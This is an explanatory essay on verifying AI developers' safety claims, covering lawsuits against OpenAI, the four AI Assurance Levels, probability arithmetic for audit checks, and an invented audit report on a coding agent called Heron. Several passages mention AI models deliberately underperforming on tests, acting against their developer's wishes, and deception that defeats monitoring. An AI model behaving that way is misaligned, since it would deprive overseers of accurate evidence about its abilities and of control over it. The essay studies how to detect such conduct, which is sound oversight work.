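No court or regulator seems to have punished an AI developer for misleading an outside evaluator. The closest cases concern what companies told customers, the public or investigators.

Two older settlements concerned companies' claims about how accurate their AI products were. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which had advertised that its software for summarising hospital records made serious errors less than once in 100,000 cases. The state alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing and agreed to explain how it calculated such figures. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which claimed that its tool could identify AI-written text with 98 per cent accuracy. The agency said that independent testing had found 53 per cent accuracy on general text. Outsiders could run that test because Workado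 sold the tool to the public.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026. PPC Land (2026) reported that the ten counts include fraudulent misrepresentation and that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable. Personal liability could deter lies better than a company fine, which shareholders pay. But the suit is mostly about harm to ChatGPT users.

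California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. He alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive, and wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He is suing under public nuisance law and a general law against unfair business practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified.

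Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. He served it with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, in late September. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the complaint describes the response as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed his office several times. No court has ruled on either account.

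If Bonta, the state's chief law enforcement officer, is right, he got much less from OpenAI with a subpoena than the three outside researchers who investigated the break-in got with no legal power. OpenAI had invited the researchers in and could expect some credit for openness, but it had good reason to expect that anything it gave Bonta would be used against it.

The lawsuit may still produce more than the subpoena did. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says discovery could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". In discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents, witnesses can be questioned under oath, and a judge settles disputes about what to withhold. Myrow adds that this depends on the case not settling before trial.

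## How much confidence can an evaluation report claim?

Evaluators must publish their conclusions long before any court decides whether a developer's statements were false. How strongly they can word those conclusions depends on how they checked the facts. Financial auditors have long handled this by offering two levels of confidence.

An auditor who signs off a company's annual accounts gives reasonable assurance, which is a high degree of confidence, short of a guarantee, that the accounts contain no material misstatement. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to change the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. The auditor tests records, confirms balances with outsiders and states positively that the accounts present the company's finances fairly.

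An accountant who reviews half-year figures usually gives only limited assurance. They mostly ask managers questions and look for figures that don't make sense together. Their conclusion is then worded negatively, saying that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the figures are materially wrong.

AI evaluators often use the negative wording too. They could truthfully write "We found no evidence that the model can carry out a cyberattack" after six months of skilled work or after one afternoon's.

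### Four levels for AI

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 to make that difference visible. Each level ties a degree of confidence to the auditor's access, time and methods. These levels are separate from Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator receives rather than how confident it can be.

| Level | Access | Duration | Main methods | Rough cost |
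|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions of one system, plus written statements about training | Weeks to a few months | Private tests, brief attempts to break the safeguards, interviews with key staff | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, samples of training data and logs, safety documents, incident records | Months at least | Rerunning some of the company's tests, matching the tested model to the released one, interviews across departments | $1 million or more |
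| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | Continuous monitoring, accounting for computing power, reviewing major decisions as they happen | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and physical sites | Continuous | Hardware attestation, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Several million dollars a year |

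The levels also differ in what an auditor could expect to find:

| Level | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
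| AAL-3 | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties, tampered hardware |
| AAL-4 | Small hidden training runs, secret systems without safeguards | Entirely new ways of cheating, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. It can run its own tests of the model, but it relies on attestations for information about training. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions wouldn't call this an audit. Their example of a conclusion at this level mentions the three weeks and the API access in the same sentence as the finding. This is good practice because someone who reads only that sentence still learns how limited the evidence is.

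At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It would probably notice if a company had tested one model and released another, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick. But the auditor still has to assume that the company isn't actively deceiving it and that the parts it sampled resemble the rest. A company like PIP, the implant maker whose staff hid the industrial silicone before each inspection, could pass an AAL-2 audit.

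AAL-3 does without most of that trust. Someone other than the developer must pay the auditor, and an oversight body reads the unredacted reports. The conclusion still depends on the monitoring working as intended and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues concede that someone who expected the company to exploit any chance to cheat wouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

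AAL-4 could be used to check an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Its methods come partly from arms control, and include taking sample chips apart to look for tampering and paying bounties to whistleblowers who reveal unaccounted-for computing power. Brundage and colleagues write in their summary that auditors at this level can rule out materially significant deception, but in their detailed description they acknowledge that no verification system gives an absolute guarantee.

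In January 2026 they judged that auditors could already reach AAL-1 and could reach AAL-2 by about the middle of the year. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but guessed that AAL-3 could become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if substantial investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

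The costs are loose estimates, as Brundage and colleagues say, and may be low. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it used about $400,000 of free computing for six days of on-site work. That computing alone would take up most of a typical AAL-1 budget.

The people who proposed the levels also have a stake in audits. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for them. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance firm, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Two of the paper's authors work for that firm, and others work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do such assessments. They know the work very well, but their recommendation that companies buy more of it deserves some caution.

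### Where the agreements of autumn 2026 fit

The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have better access than most outsiders had in January. The published terms suggest that this access doesn't amount to AAL-3, but that is an inference.

METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-3. It has employee-level access and, as AAL-3 would require, takes no payment for assessing risk. But AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors with full access to every model over several years, and METR is a single organisation and can't see the models' architecture. Its arrangement looks like AAL-2 with some features of AAL-3. Even the AAL-2 rating depends on what METR does with its access, since an evaluator that has employee-level access but never reruns the company's tests hasn't reached that level.

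Apollo Research has deep but narrow access at OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that this access covers only models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. Apollo may reach something like AAL-2 on whether models subvert their developer, but it couldn't support a conclusion at that level about OpenAI as a whole. Transluce may add some of the missing evidence in 2027, when it plans to study how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

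Independence is harder to grade. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work in which Apollo stress-tested OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme. That work gives Apollo a head start. But Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep assurance strictly separate from other services, such as consulting, and it isn't obvious whether joint research counts as one of those services.

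*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A four-month pilot with two planned reports is a reasonable start, but it won't show what changes after the pilot ends.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 also still face a technical obstacle, because they need cryptographic proofs of training that don't yet work for models of this size. The autumn agreements therefore don't change the judgement that the two highest levels are out of reach, though they should show how much of AAL-3 an evaluator can achieve without those proofs.

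### What a clean check is worth

A statement that passes a check is more likely to be true than it was before the check. How much more likely depends on how often the check catches false statements.

Suppose that 10 per cent of a developer's statements are materially wrong, that a check catches 40 per cent of the wrong ones, and that true statements always pass. Of every 1,000 statements, 900 are true and pass. Another 100 are wrong, and 60 of those pass as well. The chance that a statement which passed is wrong is:

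(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 1) = 6.25%

The evaluator has done some work and found nothing, but more than half of the original risk remains. With a check that catches 90 per cent of wrong statements, the result is:

(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 1.1%

The 10 per cent and the catch rates are both invented, so an evaluator can use the formula to compare checks but not to calculate a reliable figure for a real report.

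The assumption that true statements always pass makes little difference to a clean result. If the weaker check wrongly failed 5 per cent of true statements, the 6.25 per cent would rise to about 6.6. The assumption matters much more when a statement fails. Without false alarms, every failed statement is wrong, but if 5 per cent of true statements also failed, only 47 per cent of failures would be real errors, so the evaluator should ask the developer to explain before accusing it of anything.

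A second check helps only if it can catch errors that the first one missed. Two independent checks that each catch 40 per cent of wrong statements reduce the chance of error to about 3.8 per cent. If the second check only asks the same manager the same question again, the chance may stay at 6.25 per cent, where the first check left it.

A check can also catch most honest mistakes and still miss lies. Suppose that honest mistakes account for 8 points of the 10 per cent chance that the statement is wrong, and lies for the other 2. Suppose also that a careful reading of the documents catches 90 per cent of the mistakes but none of the lies. If the reading finds no errors, the chance that the statement is wrong falls to about 3 per cent, but lies account for roughly 70 per cent of that remaining risk. An AAL-2 audit can therefore greatly reduce the overall risk of error while doing very little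 to catch a company that sets out to deceive.

Most conclusions depend on several statements. If six statements have each passed the weaker check, and their errors are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.9375^6, or about 68 per cent. With the stronger check, that chance is about 94 per cent. An evaluator who describes each statement as "probably true" could therefore reach a conclusion that has about a one-in-three chance of depending on at least one false statement.

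### A model report

A report can show how much confidence its claims deserve by labelling each one according to how the evaluator established it. METR did something similar in its 2025 review of Anthropic, sorting its non-public evidence into existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews. The distinction is useful because staff are less likely to flatter the company in a document they wrote for their own purposes than in an answer they wrote for an evaluator.

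Heron, a coding agent, and its developer, Calder, are invented for this example. Suppose an evaluator spent eight weeks assessing Heron and published the following report on 1 December 2026.

The report covers Heron's ability to attack computer systems, the filter on the public product, and Calder's monitoring of how its staff use Heron. It doesn't cover biological risks, the security of the model's weights or Calder's other products. The assurance level is AAL-1, because the main conclusions depend on attestations.

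*Conclusions.*

- A: The version of Heron on sale is unlikely to be able to carry out a serious cyberattack without expert help.
- B: The public filter blocks most straightforward requests for help with hacking.
- C: Calder's internal use of AI poses little risk of a serious cyberattack.

*Claims.*

| | Claim | Evidence | Label | Needed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model we tested solved 3 of our 40 private hacking tasks | We ran the tasks and kept the transcripts | Directly verified | A, C |
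| 2 | The public filter blocked 188 of 200 harmful requests | We sent them from ordinary customer accounts | Directly verified | B |
| 3 | The model we tested is the one on sale | Its answers to 5,000 simple questions matched those from customer accounts, but Calder runs both services | Corroborated | A |
| 4 | A monitor reads every internal session with Heron | Two engineers, in separate interviews, described it as Calder's documents do | Corroborated | C |
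| 5 | Nobody trained Heron to do badly on hacking tasks | Attestation from the head of training | Developer's word | A, C |
| 6 | Calder's staff use no model more capable than Heron | Attestation from the chief executive | Developer's word | C |

*If an attestation is false.* If claim 5 is false, conclusions A and C are no longer supported. Heron did solve only 3 of the 40 tasks, but its score would no longer indicate the most it can do. If claim 6 is false, conclusion C is no longer supported, because a stronger model inside the company might succeed where Heron failed. Conclusion B is still supported in either case.

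*Expiry.* The conclusions lapse on 1 June 2027, or earlier if:

- Calder changes Heron's weights, system prompt or tools, or relaxes the filter.
- Calder's staff begin using a more capable model.
- Someone finds a way to make Heron much better at the hacking tasks.
- Calder withdraws or corrects an attestation.

The same arithmetic shows how much weight conclusion C can bear. Suppose that claim 1 is certain, that claim 4 has passed a check which catches 40 per cent of errors, and that the two attestations each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance that everything conclusion C needs is true is:

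1 × 0.9375 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 76%

To improve that figure, the evaluator should look for evidence on claims 5 and 6. Running another hundred hacking tasks would not improve it. A report with labels therefore also shows the next evaluator where to start.

Work labeled "directly verified" can still vary widely in quality. An evaluator that relied on error-prone AI agents to read Heron's transcripts, as METR did with the Hugging Face records, should say so next to claim 1.

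A label is also necessary when nobody has redacted anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's report contained no redactions that the company wanted comment on, but relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including internal tests and a survey.

Suppose Calder had refused to show the evaluator its training records. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Financial auditors who can't get enough evidence instead qualify their opinion or decline to give one. The financial auditors' approach is safer here, since an honest company may refuse too. The evaluator can report the refusal, leave claim 5 labelled as the developer's word, and decline to draw conclusion A, without suggesting that Calder lied.

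### STREAM and "Declare and Justify"

Two earlier proposals ask developers to be open in some of the same ways. METR staff contributed to STREAM, a standard for what companies should share to show that their evaluations are rigorous. According to METR, STREAM focused on chemical and biological weapons in late 2025, so a hacking test like the one on Heron was outside its focus.

STREAM addresses whether a developer tested its model well, while the labels in the Heron report show who established each fact. Even if a developer fully described a rigorous test, an evaluator who had only that description would have to label the result as the developer's word. The description would still be very useful, because it would let the evaluator repeat the test.

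Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, were concerned with the step from test results to a conclusion about safety. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that regulators should make developers list the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them, and that outside experts should review the justifications. For a model that already exists, they name three main assumptions:

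- The evaluators have thought of every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous task they stand for.
- The evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities.

Even if all six claims about Heron are true, conclusion A could be wrong if any of these assumptions is false. For example, the 40 tasks might test only the ability to find flaws in software, while Heron could get into a company's network by persuading an employee to reveal a password.

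Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the worry is misuse by people. Evaluators can ask experts how an attacker would proceed, and give themselves advantages attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. Justifying the assumptions is much harder when the model itself might act against its developer's wishes, because it might find a route no human expert considered, or do badly in tests on purpose.

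Claims about future models need more justification. A developer that promises to stop when a model shows early signs of a dangerous ability assumes that the signs will appear far enough ahead of the ability for someone to notice them. Barnett and Thiergart see no rigorous way to justify this assumption at present, because the signs and the ability could emerge together.

Barnett and Thiergart's proposal goes much further than a labelled report. Regulators could halt development if a developer failed to justify its assumptions adequately. Since Barnett and Thiergart believe that nobody can currently justify several of those assumptions, the rule might stop development of the most capable models. Someone who finds that too strict can still adopt the list. Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations are worth doing without such justifications, as long as nobody uses those evaluations to argue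 that a system is safe.

A good report would combine the two approaches by labeling the evidence for each fact and listing the assumptions that connect the facts to the conclusion. OpenAI similarly thinks the most useful reports specify what claim the evaluators designed their set-up to test. For Heron, that would make it obvious that 40 tasks about software flaws provide no evidence about deceiving employees.

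### Do audits create false confidence?

A company that can advertise an independent audit may seem safer than it is, and the audit could then do more harm than good. Policy analyst Keller Scholl makes an economic argument for expecting this in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, a response to a proposal from Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit. Under the proposal, the government would set safety standards and license private verifiers, and developers who volunteered for certification would gain partial protection from lawsuits.

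Scholl objects that each developer would choose its verifier. A strict verifier would lose clients to a lenient one, so verifiers would do the minimum the government required and compete on speed and cost. He compares them to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that didn't get the top rating, AAA, could go to a more compliant agency. The penalties came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

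Customers might not correct the problem, because someone buying an AI service may be happy with a lenient audit if strangers would bear most of the harm. Someone buying a building, by contrast, usually wants strict fire inspections because they would suffer in a fire. Scholl considers assigning verifiers at random, which would stop developers from shopping around, but says this would remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods.

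The objection applies to some extent beyond Fathom's proposal. Jefferson Public Radio reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind both of California's new laws on auditors, has pointed out that evaluators' contracts with the companies they evaluate can create a conflict of interest. The objection applies less to METR, which takes no fees. Random assignment also looks better after the experiment in Gujarat, where it was one of four changes that together removed most of the auditors' false reporting. Verifiers could still compete for a licence by showing an oversight body that they find more problems.

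Supporters of audits reply that vague reports cause much of the false confidence. Brundage and colleagues argue that stating an explicit level helps readers see how much they can rely on a result and which assumptions remain untested. Barnett and Thiergart claim more modestly that rigorously listing assumptions "may help" to reduce a false sense of security.

This addresses a different problem from Scholl's. A clear level can keep readers from inferring too much from an honest evaluator's report, but it can't make a lenient evaluator strict. AAA was also an explicit grade, and credit rating agencies still awarded it too leniently. If developers start to compete over assurance levels, some auditors will be tempted to award AAL-2 for work that meets only AAL-1.

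Still, an inflated assurance level should be easier to expose than an inflated credit rating. A rating was a forecast about loans, and nobody could refute it until borrowers stopped paying. An assurance level depends largely on how many months the auditor spent, whether it reran the company's tests, and which records it saw. If a report gives these details, a rival auditor or a journalist can object immediately. This works only if evaluators can disclose the limits on their access.

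Someone who reads only the headline will also miss the details in a report. If Calder announced that "independent experts found Heron unlikely to carry out a serious cyberattack", it would be quoting conclusion A almost exactly but omitting the attestation that the conclusion depends on. The evaluator could make this omission harder by putting the condition into the conclusion: "If Calder's account of its training is correct, Heron is unlikely to be able to carry out a serious cyberattack without expert help."

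There seems to be no direct evidence on whether such wording changes what readers believe. A cheap experiment could test this. Researchers could give some people the plain conclusion about Heron and others the conditional one, then ask both groups how likely a serious attack is. They could then tell both groups that the attestation was false and see who changes their estimate.
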